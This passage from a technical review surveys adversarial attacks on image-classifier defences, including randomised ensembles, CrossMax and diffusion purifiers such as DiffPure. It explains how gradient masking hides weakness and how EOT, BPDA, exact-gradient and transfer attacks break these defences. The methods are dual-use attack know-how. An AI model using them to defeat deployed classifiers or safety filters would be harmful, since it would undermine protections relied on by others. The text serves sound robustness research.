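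Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, removed the randomness from three defences by reusing the same random numbers for every picture. Randomised smoothing was just as robust with fixed noise once it used about five noisy copies of each picture, and a defence based on an energy model hardly changed. A diffusion purifier fell from 88% to 67%, but alternating between only three fixed noise patterns brought it back to 88%. Tramèr and colleagues had likewise concluded that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

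Randomness can help an attacker who is allowed to submit the same picture repeatedly. If a random defence labels a given adversarial example correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.95, it labels all 20 of 20 submissions correctly only 36% of the time. A deterministic defence gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the picture gains nothing. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. It would be a particular problem for DRIFT, which uses only one of its four filters, chosen at random, for each submission. An adversarial example that fools one of the four would succeed at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

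## Classifying noisy copies at several resolutions

The random defences described so far show the classifier one altered picture at a time, or take a vote over several. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a network to classify four noisy copies of a picture together, each at a different resolution. They also combined predictions from the network's intermediate layers using a new rule called CrossMax. Without any adversarial training, the system seemed about as robust as the best adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, and more robust than any of them on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that most of this robustness came from gradient masking.

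### Four copies in twelve channels

The defence shrinks a 32 by 32 colour picture to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges the small copies back to full size and stacks them on the original. Each of the four pictures has a red, a green and a blue channel, so the stack has twelve channels. Each copy gets its own random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels and slight changes in contrast and colour.

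Fort and Lakshminarayanan mostly started from ResNet152, a 152-layer classifier already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its first layer with one that accepts twelve channels and its last layer with one that matches the new classes, then trained the whole network briefly. They needed a low learning rate because higher rates could give equally good clean accuracy but little robustness. Robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined.

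Each pixel of the 4 by 4 copy summarises a block of 64 original pixels. A perturbation that alternates between brighter and darker from pixel to pixel mostly averages out in this copy, but one that brightens the whole block by 8/255 survives at full strength. The small copies therefore push an attacker towards smoother patterns, but they do not reduce how much the attacker may change each pixel.

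The idea came from human vision. Eyes constantly make tiny involuntary movements, called microsaccades, of about 2 to 100 arcminutes. The centre of the eye can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest of these movements shifts the image by at least one "pixel". The usual explanation is that microsaccades stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, because a person recognises an object from a stream of slightly different views, some of them blurred. They did not test this hypothesis on people. The analogy with the defence is also imperfect, since all four copies come from the same altered picture and contain the same perturbation.

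### Reading predictions from the intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer of ResNet152 to find out what an attack does inside the network. They then attacked the network's final prediction on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The classifiers on the last few layers predicted the attacker's class, while those on earlier layers mostly still predicted the correct one.

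They also attacked other layers one at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer, but attacks on early, middle or late layers had little effect on the other two groups. They concluded that a classifier combining all the layers, which they call a self-ensemble, would force an attacker to fool every layer consistently.

The experiment shows only that a perturbation made for one layer does not also fool the others, much as a perturbation made for one random crop may fail on the next. It does not show whether a single perturbation can fool many layers at once. Testing that requires attacking all of them together.

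### How CrossMax combines the predictions

The usual way to combine several predictors is to average their logits. An attacker can then concentrate on one predictor and push its logit for the wrong class so high that it dominates the average. CrossMax is meant to prevent this. Its designers took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so that a single extravagant bid does not set the price. The rule has three steps:

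1. From each predictor's logits, subtract that predictor's largest logit. Its favourite class now scores 0 and the rest are negative.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the largest score that any predictor gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, and choose the class with the highest result. For layers of a single network, which differ in quality, the rule takes a high-ranking score such as the third-highest instead.

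Suppose three networks classify a picture of a cat, and an attacker has fooled only the third:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, network 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Logits, network 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Logits, network 3 (fooled) | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Average | 3.7 | 2.3 | 7 |
| After step 1 | 0, 0, −18 | −2, −1, −19 | −5, −3, 0 |
| After step 2 | 0, 0, −18 | −1, 0, −18 | −5, −3, 0 |
| Median | 0 | −1 | −3 |

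Averaging gives "ship", while CrossMax gives "cat". In a test with ten separately trained CIFAR-10 networks and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the full rule kept 22% accuracy, compared with 4% for the median alone. Doing the two subtractions in the opposite order reduced accuracy to 0%.

### The reported accuracy

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

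| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-resolution network alone | 89.17%, 41.44% | 65.70%, 25.00% |
| With CrossMax over its layers | 87.14%, 53.12% | 65.71%, 46.29% |
| Three such networks, combined by CrossMax | 90.20%, 71.88% | 67.71%, 48.16% |
| The same with brief one-step adversarial training | 87.00%, 78.13% | 61.17%, 51.28% |

The best adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard then had robust accuracies of 73.71% and 42.67%. The comparison was unofficial because RobustBench accepts only defences with no randomness in the forward pass. The CIFAR-10 figures also come from just 128 images, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

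The attack had two weaknesses. This version of AutoAttack uses only two gradient attacks and omits Square Attack, the gradient-free search that had been most effective against k-WTA. Also, the robust accuracies in the table appear to come from classifying the finished adversarial examples once more with fresh noise. The CIFAR-100 network with CrossMax over its layers classified only 30.08% of the pictures correctly throughout the attack, compared with 46.29% in the table. Some of the difference must come from noise that happened to favour the attacker, but an attacker who can resubmit a picture can keep trying until that happens.

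### Why the gradient cancels

The arithmetic of CrossMax makes it hard to attack by gradient, whether or not the model is robust. After step 1, write aᵢ for the score that predictor i gives to some class. The class's final score is

median(aᵢ) − max(aᵢ)

so its gradient is that of the median predictor minus that of the most favourable one. Different networks tend to make the same mistakes, and a perturbation that makes one network more inclined to answer "ship" often does so for the others. In the gradient of the CrossMax score, these shared effects cancel.

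In the same three networks, before anyone has fooled the third, that network's logits are 6, 3 and 1, and CrossMax gives 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for ship. If an attacker raises the ship logit by 2 in all three networks, the average ship logit rises from 0.7 to 2.7, which is progress towards a wrong label, but the CrossMax score for ship is still −2. The cat score doesn't help the attacker either, because it stays at exactly 0, with a gradient of zero, as long as most of the networks rank cat first.

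Jordan, in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, tested the CrossMax rule on its own, using ten networks and ordinary images at a single resolution. Projected gradient descent on the CrossMax ensemble left it with 77.8% accuracy. A plain average of the ten networks scored 78.4% on the same adversarial examples, so they were hardly adversarial. Jordan then attacked the plain average and tested CrossMax on the resulting examples. Its accuracy fell to 2.2%, against 2.4% for the average itself. CrossMax had only obstructed the gradient, which an attacker could avoid by computing the gradient through the plain average instead.

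Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested for accidental masking. On a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble, they replaced the last step, which takes the second-highest score, with a mean. Robust accuracy dropped from 57.81% to 39.06%, and they argued that masking would have caused a larger drop. But using a mean leaves the second subtraction in place, and that subtraction causes the cancellation. The test was also noisy. Subtracting each predictor's maximum before taking a mean cannot change any label, yet the measured robust accuracy was 48.44% with that subtraction and 40.62% without it.

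### The independent evaluation and its error

Zhang and colleagues examined the complete defence, including its noisy copies and layer predictions. They plotted the loss around test images and found severe gradient masking, which they traced to both the randomness and the ensembling.

Both causes have known remedies. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws (EOT) to handle the noise, and can handle CrossMax by taking the gradient through a simpler combination of the predictions, as in Jordan's test. Zhang and colleagues built an adaptive attack from standard techniques and ran it in up to 20 rounds, each refining the result of the last. In November 2024 they reported that it brought accuracy close to zero.

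That result was wrong because of a coding error, which Fort (2025) describes in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The code kept the change made in each round below 8/255, but every round after the first measured its change from the already altered picture instead of the original. When Fort reran the code, the total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could take it to 160/255. Changes that large can turn any picture uniformly grey, so near-zero accuracy under them is no evidence against a defence. Zhang and Tramèr, who were first and last author of the evaluation, acknowledged the mistake.

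The corrected version appeared in February 2025 under the title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. With the budget enforced, the attack still removed most of the claimed robustness:

| Dataset | Before the adaptive attack | First report | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8% | Near zero | About 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | Near zero | About 14% |

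Fort objected that the evaluation had used a simplified model from a public demonstration. On a stronger version, which combined 54 layers of ResNet152, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20% under Fort's own adaptive attack. Fort calls this figure preliminary and the remaining robustness "non-trivial", which seems fair because an ordinary network would keep almost no accuracy. But the accuracy is less than half of the 46–48% in the original paper and of the 42.67% that adversarial training had achieved, and a better attack could lower it further.

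### Perturbations that people can recognise

The other main evidence for the defence was visual. Attacks on an ordinary classifier usually look like noise, but when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their four-resolution network with large perturbations of up to 128/255, the changes made sense to a person. One attack added an edge that split a pear into two apples, and another added dark contours that turned a white cloud into a snowy mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model whose adversarial examples typically look meaningful to people will also be robust.

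In reply, Fort showed a lecture audience in Lausanne two pictures that had fooled the self-ensemble within the normal perturbation budget. Given a short list of classes to choose from, most people also took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain. Fort argued that if a perturbation changes what a picture shows, a benchmark should not count the new label as a mistake.

An attack can change a picture so much that people misclassify it too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on a very robust, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that it then misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed their original class clearly enough to count. In 39% of those,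 most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Leaving out all 727 raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

This correction is far too small to restore the ensemble's accuracy to 61.8%. If the same 7% of pictures were invalid, accuracy would rise from 11% to about 12%. Reaching 61.8% would require about 82% of all test pictures to be invalid. The invalid share could be higher here than for the network that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, because attacks on this defence may be unusually meaningful. But two pictures shown to one audience with a short list of answers cannot establish a share close to 82%.

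Recognisable perturbations also do not prove that a model is robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves generated recognisable pictures from ordinary classifiers, which have almost no robustness. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, added noise and random shifts, and optimised all the patterns together. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) develops this into a method of generating images. A perturbation can therefore look smooth and meaningful because of how the search moves through the space of pictures. The small copies in the defended network probably have the same effect, because the gradient through them spreads evenly over whole blocks of pixels. An attack that finds only meaningful changes may therefore have missed others that would also fool the network.

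### Related designs in 2025 and 2026

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also uses intermediate layers, classifying pictures by how their features develop from layer to layer in ResNet-18. Without adversarial training, it reports 80.01% accuracy on clean pictures and 46.1% under attack, compared with 4.9% under attack for the ordinary network and 50.74% for an adversarially trained one. But in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's experiments, accuracy fell to zero at each layer they attacked directly, so a figure like 46.1% means little unless the attacker targeted the same layers that the defence uses.

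*DIGN* (2026) freezes an existing classifier, inserts small modules before its activations, and trains only those modules on adversarial examples with added Gaussian noise. The modules increase the number of parameters by about 6%. After training, the gradients for different noisy copies of an image are nearly at right angles, which makes it harder to find a perturbation that works for many copies.

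As with the Barrage of Random Transforms, such gradients may still share a weak common direction, which an attacker could find by averaging over more draws. *DIGN* also returns a single random prediction instead of taking a vote, which leaves it vulnerable to attackers who resubmit the same picture.

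## Purifying the image with a generative model

Image quilting rebuilt a picture from patches of clean photographs. A generative model has learned what natural pictures look like, so it can rebuild a picture more flexibly. Purification uses such a model to move an adversarial example back into the distribution of natural pictures, which JPEG compression was also meant to do. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified picture.

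### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Two of the nine defences from the 2018 conference worked this way. PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and so gives any picture a probability. PixelDefend's designers argued that most adversarial examples have low probability under this model. The defence looks for the most probable picture within a small distance of the input, choosing one pixel value at a time. On CIFAR-10, the designers claimed 46% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.031. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because they expected the gradient to vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing the gradient through those steps, and accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

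Defense-GAN uses a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, it looks for the z that brings G(z) closest to x and classifies G(z) instead. It searches by gradient descent from several random starting points. The designers attacked the strongest version by following the gradient through the whole search. Fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, even with no limit on how much the attack could change the image, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

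Athalye and colleagues searched among the generator's own pictures instead, by solving

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong. This succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these pictures unchanged, because the generator can already produce them. Its robust accuracy would therefore be 0%.

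The real defence resisted the attack only because its search is imprecise. The search returns a slightly different picture from the one it receives, and the differences often undo the adversarial change. A second attack, which used BPDA, reduced accuracy to 55% with L2 changes of up to about 4. The generator's range contained many adversarial examples, and the defence kept that 55% because of errors in the search, so the result is little evidence that a generative model can keep adversarial examples out.

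### DiffPure: adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models produce much better pictures than the generative models of 2018. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses one in a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture, removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, and passes the result to a standard classifier.

Diffusion time t runs from 0, a clean picture, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure takes the attacked picture x_a straight to a chosen time t*:

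x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · noise

The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90, so the formula multiplies the picture by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32. Diffusion models put pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, so converting to the 0 to 1 scale halves the noise. Relative to the slightly faded picture, its standard deviation is then about 0.17, or 43 brightness levels, while the usual budget lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

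The model then works back to t = 0 in many small steps. In the discrete version, each step is

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√aₜ) · ( xₜ − (1 − aₜ)/√(1 − αₜ) · n(xₜ, t) ) + σₜ · z

Here n(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture, aₜ is αₜ/αₜ₋₁, and z is fresh random noise, scaled by a small weight σₜ. Each step removes a little of the estimated noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.

Nie and colleagues say that the noise "washes out" the adversarial change, and they proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial pictures move closer together as the noise grows. But the theorem does not give the distance between them at t* = 0.1, and the noisy versions of a single picture and its attacked copy can still be far apart. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8 levels in every value has an L2 length of 1.74. The noise is larger in total, but its standard deviation along the direction of the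 attack is only 0.17, so the noisy versions of the original and the attacked picture are centred about ten standard deviations apart. Someone who had both pictures could tell the noisy versions apart almost perfectly, so the noise hides the change only from a denoiser that lacks this information.

The choice of t* is a compromise. With t* = 0 the purifier returns the attacked picture unchanged, and with a large t* the noise destroys the object in the picture along with the perturbation. In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best values of t* were between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

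### The results of 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images with AutoAttack, averaging the gradient over 20 draws of the noise. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 70.64% robust accuracy with a standard WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture reached 65.24% without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 reached 40.93%, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training.

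The advantage seemed larger against kinds of attack that a network had not been trained on. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. The spatial attack bends the picture slightly instead of changing its colours.

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
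| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

An adversarially trained network learns to resist a particular kind of change, whereas DiffPure uses a diffusion model trained without adversarial examples. The same diffusion model can protect any classifier that works on the same kind of image.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

An attacker who wants the exact gradient must backpropagate through every denoising step. DiffPure runs a large network about a hundred times per image, which amounts to thousands of layers. Backpropagation normally stores every layer's intermediate results, so a graphics card soon runs out of memory.

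BPDA needs no such memory, but it works poorly against diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared how several purifiers change a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression left it almost unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers noticeably changed its structure. The identity function that BPDA substitutes for the purifier therefore approximates a diffusion purifier poorly. DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, more than ten points above its result against AutoAttack.

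For their main test, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and obtains the gradient by solving a related equation in the opposite direction. This needs little memory because the solver recomputes the intermediate pictures instead of storing them. However, numerical error in the solver can make the recomputed pictures differ from the originals, and the resulting errors in the gradient usually weaken an attack.

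Randomness also makes these defences harder to evaluate. When Nie and colleagues removed the fresh noise from the denoising process, robust accuracy dropped from 70.64% to 39.86%, while clean accuracy barely changed. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also attributes the robustness of such purifiers more to randomness than to the removal of the adversarial change. But the random version may simply have been harder to attack well. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes the concern that randomness masks the gradient in these tests.

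Results in *ADBM* (2024) support the second explanation. Projected gradient descent, using the full gradient and many draws, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83% when the denoiser added fresh noise at each step, and to 41.21% with DDIM, a sampler that normally adds none. The gap was less than five points, compared with 31 in the 2022 tests.

### DiffAttack: a loss at every noise level

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, thought the main obstacle was that the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way through so many layers. They therefore gave the attack additional goals inside the purifier. At a given noise level t, let xₜ be the picture while the purifier is adding noise and x′ₜ the picture when denoising has come back to that level. The attack maximises

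L = L_class + λ · average over t of w(t) · d(xₜ, x′ₜ)

where L_class is the classifier's loss, d a distance, and w and λ are weights. The second term pushes the denoised pictures away from those they should match. At high noise levels its gradient has only a few layers to cross.

To save memory, the attack stores the image after each diffusion step and backpropagates through one step at a time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Kang and colleagues reported that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88%, well below the roughly 65% achieved by the best defences without diffusion. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13% with a ResNet-50.

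Two black-box attacks did far worse, leaving the defended model with more than 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gradient-free attacks often do worse against randomised defences, so comparing these two with the white-box attacks would not have revealed the weakness of the 2022 evaluation.

### Exact gradients

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, dropped the extra loss and computed the ordinary gradient exactly. Their method is gradient checkpointing, an established technique for training large networks:

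1. Run the purifier forwards, saving the picture and the random noise at each step but none of the network's internal results.
2. Starting from the last step, load the saved picture and noise, and run that one step again with its internal results in memory.
3. Use the chain rule to carry the gradient back across the step, clear the memory and move to the step before.

The noise has to be saved because the repeated step would otherwise give a different picture. A hundred CIFAR-10 pictures take up little more than a megabyte, so memory use hardly depends on the number of steps. Repeating the steps makes the computation take roughly twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. One experiment on DiffPure took nine days on a workstation with three modest graphics cards.

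Du and colleagues attacked 510 CIFAR-10 images using 100 steps, with 20 noise draws per step. They saved the adversarial examples, then purified and classified them again with fresh noise, either once or 50 times with the outputs averaged. They also ran this second test on earlier attacks. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the adjoint row covers only 100 images.

| Attack on DiffPure | Originally reported | Retest, one draw | Retest, average of 50 |
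|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% | 80.39% | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method (2022) | 70.64% | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Gradient through a shortened purifier (2023) | | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| DiffAttack (2023) | 46.88% | 55.49% | 61.57% |
| Exact gradient (2026) | | 45.69% | 42.75% |

The third attack, from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), was less effective than attacking with the exact gradient but took about 4 minutes per image instead of 18.

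The exact attack uses only the classifier's ordinary loss, so the gradient evidently remains usable after passing through a hundred denoising steps. Inaccurate gradients had been a bigger problem than vanishing ones. The result agrees well with the 41% to 46% in *ADBM*, whose attack used the full gradient two years earlier.

The change was even greater for an older purifier from *Stochastic Security*, which takes 1,500 small random steps towards pictures that a network scores as more natural. Hill helped design it and was one of the three who attacked it in 2026. Its accuracy was 54.90% in the original test, which used BPDA. The 2026 team trained a version with a smooth activation function to give the attack a usable gradient. This version's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact attack.

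### One draw, ten or fifty

The adjoint row in the table is strange because accuracy is much higher in the retest than in the original test. This may be partly because the two tests count successful attacks differently. A random purifier can cause a wrong label by chance, so if an attack stops at the first wrong label, the test counts an accident as a success. Du and colleagues warn that this overstates the attack's strength. Counting these chance errors lowered DiffPure's apparent robustness, which poor gradients had inflated.

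Robust accuracy can mean three different things here:

- The share of pictures that get the right label in one fresh draw. This matches a defender who purifies each picture once and an attacker with one try.
- The share that get the right label when the defender averages the outputs of many draws. This is less noisy but multiplies the defender's costs.
- The share that get the right label in every one of several draws. This matches an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

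Averaging can raise or lower accuracy. A picture that gets the right label in 70% of draws will nearly always get it from the average of 50, while one that gets it in 30% will nearly always be mislabelled. Averaging therefore raised accuracy under BPDA, which left most pictures correctly labelled in most draws, and lowered it slightly under the exact attack. It also makes results more reliable. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with a single draw and from 55% to 58% with 50.

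Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, measured the risk from repeated submission. These are their results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Right in an average draw | Right in every draw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 76.27% | 40.82% |
| Projected gradient descent with EOT | 69.80% | 41.02% |
| DiffHammer | 66.62% | 35.16% |

Even without an attack, DiffPure mislabels almost a quarter of the pictures at least once, so the last column includes many errors that the purifier makes on its own. In that column, BPDA also does as well as projected gradient descent, which suggests that an attacker with several tries hardly needs a good gradient.

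For perturbations of up to 8/255, the *DiffHammer* paper reports 41.7% for one draw and 59.6% for ten. It labels both figures as robustness, but they must be attack success rates, because robustness cannot rise when the attacker gets more tries. For about 46% of the images, the attack succeeded in some draws and failed in others.

### DiffHammer: choosing which draws to attack

DiffHammer also changes how the attacker averages gradients. EOT assumes that one perturbation can fool most draws of the noise. But suppose half of the draws give a wrong label only if the attacker moves the picture far enough in one direction, and the other half only if it moves far enough in the opposite direction. The gradients cancel, so the picture stays where it is and fools neither half. If the attacker used only the gradients from one half, the picture would fool every draw in that half.

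*DiffHammer* calls this the gradient dilemma and addresses it by alternating between two stages. The attacker first estimates which of the sampled draws a single perturbation could fool together and gives those draws more weight, then changes the image using the weighted gradient. If all the draws share a weakness, the weights are equal and the method is the same as EOT.

To save time, the attack backpropagates through the purifier only once per step. It computes the classifier's gradient at every purified picture, which is quick, and carries the weighted average of these gradients back through one representative draw. This is more accurate than BPDA, which skips the purifier on the backward pass, but it still assumes that all the draws respond to the input in much the same way.

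Against DiffPure, the attack came close to its best result in 26 steps, while projected gradient descent needed more than 110. The attack was also stronger in the end, but only by about 3 points in an average draw and 6 over repeated draws.

### DiffBreak: attacking the diffusion model itself

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) challenges the basic idea of purification. It argues on theoretical grounds that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly manipulates the diffusion model, so that denoising no longer leads back to natural images and its outputs follow a distribution that suits the attacker. The paper attributes the defence's earlier success to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purified each image only once, and concludes that purification collapses once the attacker can resubmit an image.

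Defense-GAN had a simpler form of the same weakness, because its generator could produce adversarial examples. With a diffusion model, the attacker does not have to find an adversarial example directly, because the purification steps can lead to one.

DiffBreak also includes an attack that makes smooth, gradual changes over large areas. These look more like ordinary variation between pictures, so a denoiser is less likely to remove them. In tests by *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both DiffPure with a newer diffusion model and a purifier with a single denoising step. These figures are not comparable with the 42.75% under the exact attack at 8/255, because the smooth attack limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look, rather than the largest change to any pixel.

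### One surrogate purifier for the whole family

The attacks described so far require knowledge of the purifier's details. In July 2026, Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested an attack without this knowledge. They ran projected gradient descent through one simple purifier, a DDIM sampler with three denoising steps, followed by a standard ResNet-50. The attack used 40 steps, with five noise draws per step, and a budget of 4/255. They then tested the resulting images on eight other purifiers in front of the same ResNet-50, without any queries or adjustments.

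The table shows the share of 500 ImageNet pictures that each system mislabelled.

| Purifier | No attack | Attack on the bare classifier | Attack through the DDIM purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% |
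| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| Sample-specific noise | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

DiffPure makes barely more mistakes than on clean pictures when the attacker ignores purification, but it fails on nearly two thirds of pictures when the attacker has prepared the attack on a different purifier. The average failure rate over the eight purifiers is 79.5%. The paper's figure of 80.4% also counts the classifier without a purifier. Choosing among these purifiers at random would give little protection, because the same picture often fools several of them.

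The purifier in the last row, from *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), sets the amount of noise for each picture according to the diffusion model's estimate of how unnatural the picture is. Of all the diffusion purifiers, it made the fewest mistakes on clean pictures and the most under transfer attacks. This may be because it adds too little noise to pictures that the attack has made look natural.

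All the systems share one classifier, and the attacker has its weights, so the test is closer to a grey-box attack than to a fully black-box one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer. When they used a mean filter instead of the DDIM purifier as the surrogate, the attack fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of the pictures. This shows that the choice of surrogate purifier matters, but it does not show that the attack would work on a classifier the attacker had never seen.

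They also measured which pixels in each purifier's output still respond to small random changes in the input. The maps were similar for every pair of purifiers, even pairs as different as JPEG and DiffPure. A perturbation concentrated where a strong purifier's output remains sensitive therefore has a good chance of surviving a weaker purifier.

### Purification and adversarial training under the same attack

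The same study includes adversarially trained classifiers at the same budget. Plain projected gradient descent with full access to the weights fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2% of the pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 behind DiffPure failed on 63.6%, even though the attacker had no access to DiffPure. Attacks transferred between adversarially trained classifiers only 5.8% of the time on average. The attacks on adversarially trained classifiers ran for 10 steps instead of 40, but the gap is large.

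Exact gradients allow a closer comparison. The adversarial training figures below are the best without extra data in Nie and colleagues' 2022 tables, measured with AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes a version of projected gradient descent, so the adversarially trained networks should do at least about as well against projected gradient descent alone.

| Classifier and budget | Adversarial training | DiffPure, 2022 | DiffPure, exact gradient, one draw | DiffPure, exact gradient, average of 50 |
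|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 65.24% | 70.64% | 45.69% | 42.75% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, L2 0.5 | 78.32% | 78.58% | 70.00% | 77.65% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 37.89% | 40.93% | 24% | 22% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2, L-infinity 4/255 | 39.25% | 44.39% | 33% | 34% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure scores more than 20 points below adversarial training, and the best adversarially trained network has since reached 75.28%. The ImageNet results with exact gradients come from only 100 images, so the difference of about 5 points in the last row could be due to chance.

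The second row is the best evidence for purification. Against L2 changes of up to 0.5, a defender who averages over 50 draws gets about the same robust accuracy as with adversarial training, keeps 94.6% clean accuracy, and doesn't have to retrain the classifier. An L2 length of 0.5 is less than a third of the L2 length that the usual L-infinity budget permits, so the noise covers these changes much better than the larger ones. This defence requires 50 purifications per picture, each with about a hundred runs of a large network.

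Purification also suits models that their users cannot retrain. In the 2026 test with shopping pages, diffusion purifiers protected a web agent much better than JPEG did, even under adaptive attack. But the user needs a diffusion model trained on pictures similar to those it will purify. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a purifier trained on photographs of food, accuracy under the exact attack was 7.65%. A purifier trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures raised it to 37.89%, slightly higher than with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

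Purification can also be combined with adversarial training. In 2022, Nie and colleagues put DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier and reported higher robust accuracy than with either alone. However, their attack used gradients from the adjoint method, which made it too weak to establish the gain, and *DiffHammer* reports that common purifiers can make a robust classifier worse. Other researchers use adversarial examples to train the diffusion model itself. *ADBM* trains the model to turn noisy adversarial examples back into the clean originals, which gives up some of the independence from particular attacks that made purification attractive.

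*TARO*, one of the newest purifiers, uses a diffusion model to optimise the image instead of running the usual denoising process once. It remained substantially more robust than DiffPure, both under DiffBreak's smooth attack and against examples that the attack had produced for DiffPure. Evaluators have misjudged optimisation loops before, in Defense-GAN and in the 1,500-step purifier, so the strength of this result depends on how accurately the attack followed the gradient through TARO's loop.

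## Nine defences tested by attackers without access to the model

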